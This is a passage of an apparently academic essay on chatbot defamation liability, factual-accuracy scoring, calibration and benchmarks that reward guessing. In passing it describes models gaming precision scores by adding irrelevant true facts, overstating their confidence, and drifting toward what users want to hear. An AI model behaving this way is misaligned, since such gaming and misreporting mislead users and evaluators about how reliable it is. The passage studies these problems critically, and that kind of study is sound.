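*Walters* does not go that far. The most useful warnings in that case were specific. ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the document he wanted it to summarise, which gave him a strong reason to distrust the summary. A reader who sees only a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" cannot tell which accusation to doubt. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories may be wrong" on every page would not expect to escape liability for falsely calling a man a murderer. The person accused has also never agreed to the chatbot's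 terms, and may not know that the chatbot exists.

Google's position in the Keene case is also hard to reconcile with its claims about its product. After the Munich ruling, a spokesperson said the company invested heavily to ensure that "the vast majority" of Overviews were accurate. If that is true, ordinary users have good reason to treat an Overview as factual. Inforrm similarly expects warnings to become less effective as people trust AI more. This is the "accuracy paradox" that Li, Yi and Chen describe, and it makes readers more likely to believe a rare false accusation.

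So far, American judges have mostly postponed deciding what effect disclaimers have. Judge Adams would not consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of their wording and who saw them. Bot Mutiny reports that the court in the Keene case treated it as a disputed fact whether a disclaimer had appeared. Hedging a particular accusation, such as by writing that someone "may have" committed a crime, differs from posting a standing notice and raises its own problems.

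### Liability after notice

*Large Libel Models?* (2023), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, proposes a way to establish fault. A developer usually does not know in advance that its system will falsely accuse a particular person of a crime, but it does know after that person writes in, quotes the statement and explains what is wrong with it. If the system keeps making the accusation and the company does nothing, a court could find that the company knew the statement was false, which would satisfy even the actual malice standard. According to the summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh also thinks that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, does not protect AI companies.

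This approach answers Judge Cason's objection because it does not make a company liable merely for running a model that makes mistakes. The burden on the company is also fairly small, since it has to deal only with reported accusations. Starbuck and Keene are both relying on this approach. The Munich court came close to it when considering whether to limit Google's duty to cases in which someone had complained.

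Its most obvious weakness is that it does nothing about harm that occurs before the complaint. Wolf River learned of the false report of a lawsuit from customers who had already left. If an employer rejects a job applicant after a chatbot search, the applicant may never learn why.

It is also unclear which later statements one complaint covers. Keene complained in 2025 about a false life sentence, and his amended complaint alleges that an Overview repeated it in June 2026, which looks like the same error. But he also objects to a September 2026 Overview that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and Google could not have learned that this was wrong from a complaint about a life sentence for murder. Starbuck's complaints about Bard raise the same problem across different models. Judge Adams was willing to consider them partly because Google had merged Bard into Gemini. As with corrections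 under the GDPR, the duty may have to cover other wordings and later models, but it would go too far if it covered everything negative about a person.

False complaints are the most serious risk. A politician with a real conviction for bribery could write to every AI company and deny it. Investigating the denial means paying someone to read court records, while blocking the statement costs almost nothing and avoids a lawsuit, so some true and important information would disappear. American law provides some protection, because a bare denial does not by itself show that a publisher knew the statement was wrong. A better complaint system would also ask for evidence, such as a court record or a copy of the chatbot's cited source showing that it doesn't contain the accusation.

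The Munich approach offers less protection. Google had to prove that customers' complaints about unanswered calls and letters were true, although it had no way to know what had happened between the publisher and its customers. If courts apply this requirement widely, AI summaries may leave out many accurate warnings about bad businesses. Google could reduce the problem by writing that some reviewers report such difficulties, a claim it can check against the reviews, instead of stating the difficulties as facts.

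### Defective design as the test of fault

Another approach is to examine how the company built the system. In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Nina Brown, who teaches communications law at Syracuse University, proposed borrowing from product liability, where a claimant can often show that a product was defective by identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. Volokh similarly suggested that a private person could prove negligence by pointing to a safeguard the company should have used, such as software to check whether the quotations in an answer exist.

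This would have filled a gap in Walters's case. He could have argued that OpenAI should have stopped ChatGPT from summarising documents it could not open, instead of arguing that OpenAI should not have released a model that makes mistakes. The Munich court described another safeguard when it said Google could compare an Overview with its sources. Even a simple check of whether the page cited for an accusation mentioned the accused would have flagged the law firm's article.

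A well-known formula from an American case of 1947 shows how a court might judge such a safeguard. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability that it prevents a harm, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose a system generates a million answers a day that accuse a named person of a crime, and 1 in 1,000 is false. An extra check costs one cent per answer and catches half of the false accusations. It would cost $10,000 a day and stop 500 of them, or $20 for each. A false accusation of a crime usually does far more than $20 of harm, so on these figures the company should have used the check.

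But the check will also block some true accusations. If it blocks 2% of them, the company will withhold about 20,000 true statements a day, or 40 for every false one it stops. If it blocks 0.1%, the company will withhold about two for every false one. The withheld statements may include news reports about convicted criminals and corrupt officials. A court that looked only at the cost in dollars could therefore require a design that leaves the public worse informed. To avoid this, it would need good measurements of how often the check blocks true accusations and how often it misses false ones.

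Proving a better design is also expensive. A claimant would need internal test results and an expert who could explain them to a jury, which would be a heavy burden for a small business or a teacher. Developers change their models so often that the parties might argue for years about a system that no longer exists. A safeguard that looks obvious after one mistake may not have looked important beforehand, when thousands of mistakes were possible.

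Public figures face a further obstacle because the Constitution requires them to prove actual malice, and negligent design does not meet that standard. They probably cannot avoid the rule by calling the case a product liability claim. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court applied the actual malice standard to a public figure's claim for emotional distress because he was still seeking damages for speech. A public figure would have to show something closer to recklessness, such as that a company ignored tests in which most of its model's answers to a certain kind of question were false.

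A complaint about one false accusation can help a company improve its system's design, because a good investigation may reveal the fault that caused the error. If Google had found that its system merged the Munich publisher with another business because their names appeared in similar contexts, it could have looked for other businesses with the same problem. When the next person sues, a company that has kept blocking single sentences without looking for the cause will have a harder time arguing that it took reasonable care.

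## Whether these definitions fit open-ended answers

Advertising, medical device, personal records and defamation law all require some kind of accuracy, so it can seem a small step to require it of every answer a chatbot gives. The argument for that step has four premises:

1. The law demands accuracy where people rely on information.
2. People rely on generated answers in the same way.
3. Testers can measure how accurate those answers are.
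4. Someone is able to make them more accurate.

### Reliance and the power to improve

The law does not generally require information to be accurate just because people rely on it. People rely on guidebooks, encyclopaedias and well-informed friends, but the law mostly does not penalise their errors. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that even the few duties to tell the truth in EU law tend to be vague or aspirational. Where the law does demand accuracy, there is usually a reason besides reliance. For example, an advertiser profits from its claim, and a credit bureau's report helps a lender judge someone who had no say in what it contains. A duty to answer every factual question accurately would therefore be new law, and its supporters would have to justify it by the harm that wrong answers do.

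There is good reason to think people rely on chatbots for some questions. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes the public as poorly equipped to assess medical content and vulnerable to fluent but wrong answers. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), which applies US consumer protection law to chatbots, argues that disclaimers may not prevent reasonable reliance where customers expect authoritative advice, as they might from a tax preparer's chatbot. But it is too strong to say that people rely on chatbots in the same way they rely on professionals. Someone might ask a chatbot for a birthday poem, a film recommendation and a drug dose, and only the dose calls for the trust they would place in a pharmacist. The developer often cannot tell in advance which answers people will act on.

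Developers can reduce errors. Web search alone roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in the *HalluHard* test. Particular training techniques are less dependable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) applied five published methods for improving factual accuracy to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None improved its accuracy substantially. One method produced a small gain on biographies, and another scored well on one measure, but only because it had shortened most answers to a sentence or less. The study used smaller training budgets than the original papers, and larger models might respond better. Even so, a law that ordered developers to use a particular training method might achieve nothing. Requiring them to show that errors had fallen would be safer, but it would depend on being able to measure accuracy.

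### What each definition takes for granted

The existing legal definitions judge different things:

| Area of law | What is judged | Against what | Who may complain | Is care a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product claims | The seller's claim about its product | Evidence the seller held when it made the claim | The FTC, or a state attorney general under state law | No, if the evidence is inadequate |
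| Medical devices | Performance for the intended use | A reference standard or a comparable device | Mainly the regulator, which usually reviews the device before sale | No, if the device performs too poorly |
| Records about people | A report or other personal data | The facts, the purpose of the record and, for credit reports, whether an entry misleads | The person described, or a regulator | Largely, but the company must still correct errors |
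| Defamation | A statement about an identifiable person or company | Whether its substance is true | The person or company it harms | Usually in US claims for damages, but not against a German order to stop |

Substantiation law applies to specific claims a seller makes about its product. A chatbot's answer may contain 20 specific claims, but they are usually about subjects like tax or train times, not about the chatbot. Device law relies on a stated use and a reference standard, but a general chatbot has no single use, and many of its answers have no independent reference to check them against.

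Records law works best when a company keeps an identifiable file that it can correct, but a language model contains no such file. Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue in *Accuracy paradox* that the GDPR's accuracy principle assumes a company can end the harm from an error by finding and correcting it.

Defamation law fits generated text well, but only when there is an identifiable victim. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this law already has the tools it needs, without new rights or legal categories. People have long brought defamation claims over mistakes in the design or operation of machines, even when nobody intended to write the false statement. The argument is persuasive for false accusations, but defamation law doesn't cover errors that defame nobody, such as a wrong drug dose or filing deadline.

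### A surgeon and her namesake

An invented case shows how far the definitions diverge. Before an operation, a patient asks a general chatbot whether the knee surgeon, Dr. Anna Reyes, is safe. Nine of the chatbot's ten statements are true and cover her medical school, residency, year of licensing, board certification, hospital, specialty, research, teaching post and usual waiting time. The tenth is that a medical board suspended her licence in 2021 for operating while drunk. That happened to a different Anna Reyes in another state, but the patient cancels the operation.

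Advertising law covers the developer's claims about its chatbot, so it applies to this answer only indirectly. If the developer advertises that 90% of the chatbot's statements are true and has good tests to support the figure, buyers should expect answers like this one, with nine true statements out of ten. But if many buyers took the figure to mean that 90% of answers are entirely true, this one would count as wrong.

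Device law does not apply, because checking a surgeon's record is not diagnosing or treating a disease, but its method gives a very different result. If a company sold the chatbot for the single stated use of warning patients about surgeons whom a medical board had disciplined, the board's register would be the reference standard. The answer about Reyes would then be a false positive, regardless of its nine true statements. If few surgeons had been disciplined, false positives could make up a large share of the tool's warnings, as they do in tests for rare diseases.

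The US credit reporting act probably does not apply either, since the patient is not deciding whether to give Reyes credit, insurance or a job. It would apply if a hospital bought the same profile from a background-check company before hiring her. The report of a suspension would be inaccurate and easy to verify, and the company would struggle to defend procedures that did not compare licence numbers.

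If Reyes worked in the EU, she could ask the developer to correct the statement without proving any loss. The developer might defend its earlier conduct by showing it had taken reasonable steps, but it would still have to deal with her request. Indian law is narrower because its accuracy duty applies to generated text about a person if someone uses the text in a decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

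Reyes's strongest claim is in defamation. The tenth statement is a false statement of fact, it reached a patient, and Reyes lost an operation because of it. The true details make it more damaging, because they convince the patient that the chatbot has found the right surgeon. In the United States she would still have to prove fault, probably negligence if the court treated her as a private person. She could argue that the developer should have checked whether the page about the suspension matched her state and hospital.

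### Fiction, disputes, pressure and repetition

Suppose instead that the user had asked for a crime story about a drunken surgeon and happened to name her Anna Reyes. The suspension would then be part of the plot, and a reasonable reader would not take it as fact. The "careless speech" that Wachter and colleagues want developers to reduce also excludes such a story, because it covers only answers to factual prompts, and only when the system presents those answers as authoritative or factually correct. The story would lose this protection if the user asked whether it was true and the chatbot said yes.

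The patient might also have asked whether the robotic method Reyes uses is safer than ordinary surgery, and experts might disagree. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that it is hard to judge whether a statement is true when it is vague or subjective, or when there is no consensus on it. *Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly notes that in legal research it may be impossible to say whether an answer is a hallucination. A tester could still check whether the chatbot describes the dispute accurately. "Surgeons agree that robotic surgery is safer" would be false if surgeons were evenly divided, even if the robotic method later proved safer.

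A user who wants a bad answer can often get one by pressing for it. If someone demands "the worst thing you can find about Reyes" and rejects every mild reply, that user has good reason to doubt the accusation they eventually get. Reyes would have a weaker defamation claim if only this user read the accusation. The developer could also fairly say that its advertised error rate described ordinary use. But users can also press without malice. An anxious patient might ask "Are you sure she's safe?" three times, and Li and colleagues point out that emotional wording can change a model's answers. A developer that excluded every persistent user from its tests would miss some of the people most likely to act on a false accusation.

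Finally, the patient might ask the same question again and get ten true statements. The first answer has already caused a cancellation, and the second does not undo it. Reyes needs a copy of the text the patient saw to claim defamation. For a correction or a performance test, the relevant fact is how often the accusation appears, so a developer would learn very little by asking only once.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

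To estimate the accuracy of long answers, testers usually split them into single claims and check each one. Language models can carry out every step:

1. Split each sentence into separate facts. "Reyes trained in Boston and moved to Ohio in 2012" becomes two claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Dr. Anna Reyes, the knee surgeon".
3. Search for sources. VeriScore, the scoring system that Amatya and colleagues used, checks each claim against ten web search results.
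4. Mark the claim as supported or unsupported. Some systems also mark whether a source contradicts it.

If an answer contains *T* claims and sources support *S* of them, its precision is

*P* = *S*/*T*.

Precision alone would reward a chatbot for giving one safe sentence, so some testers also measure whether the answer contains enough supported facts. They choose an expected number, *K*, and calculate

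*R* = min(1, *S*/*K*).

Amatya and colleagues then combine the two as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), with *K* set at 20 for biographies. If a checker correctly marked the answer about Reyes, *P* would be 9/10, or 90%, and *R* would be 9/20, or 45%. The combined score would be 60%, so a company could truthfully report either 90% or 60% for the same text.

The checker could also give the answer a score of 100%. When it searches for "Anna Reyes licence suspended", it may find the page about her namesake, make the same mistake as the chatbot, and mark the false claim as supported.

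### How well automated checkers agree with people

Splitting an answer into claims usually works well, but the results can vary between runs. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer, and the model had missed three claims. But when Amatya and colleagues ran their scoring system twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

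Checking the claims is harder. In the same study, two researchers independently labelled 300 claims. The automatic checker agreed with their consensus on 84% of claims, while the researchers agreed with each other on 78%. Among the claims on which both researchers agreed, 97% of the checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. One reason is that it rejects true claims when the search results contain no source for them. Its scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

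Measured accuracy also depends on the sources used to check the answers. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers. In a lawsuit over an advertised accuracy rate, the developer would therefore prefer web search results and the plaintiff would prefer Wikipedia.

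LLM fact-checkers can be least accurate on the claims that matter most, those that directly answer the user's question. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three people labelled each claim using a fixed set of trusted sources. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the claims, given the text of the relevant web page. GPT-5.1 matched the human labels 74% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 matched them 75% of the time, but on claims that directly answered the question, the rates were 71% and 67%. Newer models may do better.

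Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, so an ordinary average mostly reflected supporting details. The sources were not enough to determine whether 29% of the claims were true. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so a score should be reported with its date and a list of sources.

Human checking is expensive, and it is unreliable on difficult material. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to check each claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer. To support an error rate below 1 faulty answer in 1,000, reviewers would have to check 3,000 answers and find no errors, which would cost about $250,000 at that price.

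In Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in research reports on questions they had posed in their own fields. The researchers had hidden some claims with known answers in the reports, most with deliberate errors. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which AI checkers challenged the existing labels with evidence and the specialists decided whether each challenge was right. People and automatic checkers may therefore do best together, with people concentrating on the disagreements.

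Some studies report closer agreement between automatic and human scores. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), the automatic evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human judgments, where 1 is a perfect linear match. But an evaluator can rank systems in nearly the right order and still score many individual claims incorrectly.

An imperfect checker is good enough for some legal purposes. A developer can use one to compare two versions of its chatbot, because many of the checker's mistakes will affect both scores. A developer that wants to advertise an accuracy rate should also have people check a sample and should explain how it calculated the figure. A court deciding whether a medical board suspended Reyes should consult the board's register and ignore the score.

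Users often don't get even an imperfect measure of answer quality. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative AI services' terms, criticises those terms for omitting quality measures that would help consumers judge whether answers are acceptable.

### What a perfect score can hide

If the chatbot had given only the nine true statements, its precision would have been 100%. But if Reyes had really lost four malpractice cases in two years, the answer would have been dangerously incomplete. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) measures such omissions by calculating what share of the relevant facts in a set of documents appears in the answer. This works if the documents include the court records, but someone still has to decide which facts are relevant.

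A developer can also raise a chatbot's precision by having it add easy facts. If the chatbot added 90 true statements about the hospital's address, parking and opening hours to its original answer about Reyes, precision would rise from 90% to 99%, but the false accusation would be just as harmful. Amatya and colleagues found a similar weakness in a training method that rewarded supported claims. The reward tended to rise with the number of true but irrelevant claims. When they stopped counting irrelevant claims as correct, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions for the methods that gave long answers.

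True statements can mislead through what they imply. "Two patients died within a month of seeing Dr. Reyes" suggests that she made fatal mistakes, but both might have died in the same car crash. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content with a false or unsupported implied meaning. The order in which true statements appear can also mislead. To test fact-checkers on this problem, *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced a set of texts in which each claim is correct but the overall story is false.

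Splitting a sentence can also remove a condition that made it true. For example, "the operation is safe for patients under 60 without heart disease" could become "the operation is safe". *TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this by recording each basic fact with its qualifiers.

Advice may not be scored at all. *MAD-Fact* (2025), for example, removes instructions, suggestions and subjective statements before it checks an answer. It would not score "Find another surgeon", although that advice could affect the patient more than any of the ten facts.

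Several legal definitions are broader than these scores. The FTC considers what an advertisement implies, and a credit report can be inaccurate because it misleads. One way to test an answer's overall effect is to ask whether the user would significantly change their mind after researching the topic for a day. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* discusses this question as part of a method for cross-examining models. Reyes's patient would change their mind about the suspension after reading the register. The question also covers omissions and misleading emphasis, but someone has to do the research to answer it reliably.

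### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues go further and argue that pursuing accuracy can itself cause harm. They call accuracy necessary but insufficient, and worry that users and regulators will treat a high accuracy rate as proof that a system is trustworthy.

Users may apply a system's average accuracy to the answer in front of them and stop checking it. Li and colleagues warn that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% is a serious problem in law or medicine, because users cannot tell which answers are wrong. They cite a survey in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. That fits their argument, but the survey relied on self-reports and did not show that greater accuracy caused people to think less critically.

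Regulators may overlook harmful answers that contain no false statement. A chatbot might give a product's correct price and a working link, but recommend it only because the chatbot's developer is paid to promote it. It might also flatter a user or present the majority view as though nobody disagreed. Li and colleagues fear that rules focused on accuracy would encourage developers to favour safe, conventional answers, leaving less room for minority views. They also note that a model can do well on single questions but become less reliable in a long conversation as it adapts to what the user wants to hear.

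The best reply to the concern about users is that greater accuracy usually prevents more harm than over-trust creates. If users check right and wrong answers equally often and their checks catch every error, the share of answers that mislead someone is the error rate multiplied by the share of answers left unchecked. If 10% of answers are wrong and users check half of all answers, 5% mislead someone. If the error rate falls to 1% and users stop checking entirely, only 1% do.

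The paradox is more plausible for careful professionals. If a tool gets 10% of its citations wrong, a lawyer who checks 95% of the citations will miss errors in 0.5% of the total. If a better tool gets 1% wrong but the lawyer stops checking, that share doubles to 1%. This calculation leaves out that people may also trust a more accurate system with more dangerous tasks. Law firms and hospitals therefore have good reason to keep checking as their tools improve, but most of the public would still be better off with a more accurate chatbot.

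The concern about regulators is stronger, because a developer can improve a crude score by adding irrelevant facts. But the regulator can use a better measure, such as one that counts serious omissions and gives more weight to claims that answer the question. Hidden advertising and the loss of minority views need separate rules, since making a chatbot less accurate would not solve either problem.

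Li and colleagues suggest assessing the developer's organisation, the model and each application separately. For each application, the deployer would examine whether users can check and challenge the answers. A service that helps patients choose surgeons could show the licence number and state beside every reported sanction and link to the official register. Reyes's patient would then have a good chance of noticing that the suspended surgeon was someone else.

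## Calibration and the duty to express uncertainty

A chatbot could also have warned Dr. Reyes's patient that it was unsure which Anna Reyes the medical board had suspended. Such warnings are useful if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true. Even a calibrated system will be wrong in about 100 of every thousand statements it makes with 90% confidence, and courts and legislators have to decide whether the stated doubt affects the legal claims of people harmed by those errors.

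### Measuring calibration

Testers ask a system many questions with known answers and have it state its confidence each time. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. An invented test of 1,000 answers might produce these results:

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
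| 60% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

(0.2 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 15) = 9.5 percentage points.

The calibration error depends on how the testers group the answers. If they put all 1,000 answers in one group, the average confidence is 83.5%, the accuracy is 78%, and the error falls to 5.5 points, because underconfidence on some answers offsets part of the overconfidence on others. A company that advertises a low calibration error should therefore disclose how it grouped the answers.

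The Brier score avoids this problem. For each answer, testers take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 or 0.

Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the score if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right, so it gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

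A calibrated system can still fail to show users which answers to trust. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. Suppose two chatbots each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. One states 80% confidence every time. The other states 95% on 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% on the other 200, of which 40 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second shows users which answers to check. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the first.

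The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a better score therefore does not by itself show that calibration improved. Calibration error also does not measure hallucination, since a system that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

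Kalai and Vempala proved that under certain conditions, a calibrated model must hallucinate at some minimum rate. Their result concerns base models, which have had only the initial training to predict text. They also use "calibrated" differently, to mean that a model generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text, whether or not it ever states a confidence level.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It rests on three steps:

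1. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often the next fact from the same source would be new. Alan Turing devised this estimate.
2. A calibrated model has to produce unfamiliar statements about as often as real text does.
3. The model cannot tell which unfamiliar statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the unfamiliar statements it produces are false.

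With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, this gives

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *M* is the share of facts seen exactly once, *C* is the model's miscalibration, *F*/*H* is the ratio of true facts to plausible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents. Suppose half the lunch facts in a million documents appear once, miscalibration is 5%, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. The model must then hallucinate at least 50 − 5 − 0.03 − 0.7, or about 44%, of the time when it writes about lunches.

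The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that the model receives no prompt. It also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) explains that without one of these regularity assumptions, the error term grows with the training set until the bound no longer rules anything out. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type and size of the model and the data, so the formula is unsuitable for predicting a particular chatbot's error rate.

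The original bound is also too weak in some cases. A birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points from the bound. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version that subtracts only about half a point for birthdays and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in a very large training set, a calibrated base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong.

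They also derived a more general result by using a language model to classify sentences as valid or invalid. The test sentences are an even mix of the two, and the model counts as accepting a sentence if it gives it more than a certain probability. If there are far more possible errors than valid answers, a calibrated base model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies these sentences. This result also covers mistakes unrelated to rare facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

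A developer could not use either theorem to argue in court that false answers are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The theorems also give no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, so they do not excuse a chatbot that invents facts about well-known court cases.

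### Why exams teach models to guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but developers usually judge their models with tests that mark each answer right or wrong. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score an admission of uncertainty below a helpful answer with factual errors.

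They propose to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 by mistake.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. One that is 70% sure should abstain, because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

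The paper's 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how scoring affects the ranking of models. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. Deducting 1 point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead, with −0.05 points per question compared with −0.56 for o4-mini.

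The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% under ordinary scoring. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the same method raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to leave out the method, even though it reduces hallucinations.

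Stating a penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain, but no information about when it is likely to be wrong. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points they would still have scored better by never answering.

### Confidence and abstention in 2026

The best models can now state their confidence about as well as a person on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Each model answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.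 Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

Other tests found serious overconfidence in strong models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers with 90–100% confidence. In one condition, its average confidence on 123 such answers was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the testers buried the relevant evidence among other material.

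In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis, then had it try. On the 87 conjectures left after an audit, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, and it resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. A constant estimate of 10.3%, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.09. Resolving about nine open conjectures is impressive, but someone planning work around the model's estimates would have expected about 54.

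A model's stated confidence can also be no guide to whether a particular answer is correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged writers' ages from their writing. For five of them, judgments made with higher confidence were not more often correct, and stated confidence was a better guide to which model was answering than to whether it was right. The task was narrow and unusual, so the result may not apply to ordinary factual questions.

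Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, accounts for abstention in its main score for factual knowledge. Its AA-Omniscience index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model abstains, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents the penalty for wrong guesses as the benchmark's distinguishing feature.

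A high abstention rate does not prove that a model abstains based on how likely it is to be right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions with stated confidence thresholds for answering. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The wording of the instruction strongly affected abstention, while the threshold had almost no effect.

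Larger models seem to do better. The four models in the 2026 journal paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or other features did. A regulator checking a developer's claim about abstention should still vary the threshold, as Moon did, and look at which questions the model declines.

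### What users do with a stated doubt

Even a well-calibrated warning prevents harm only if users understand it and act on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

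A small change in wording can therefore decide whether a hedge works. People also interpret the same phrase differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Percentages are more precise. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which expressing confidence as a number improved people's performance and helped them decide when to trust an AI system.

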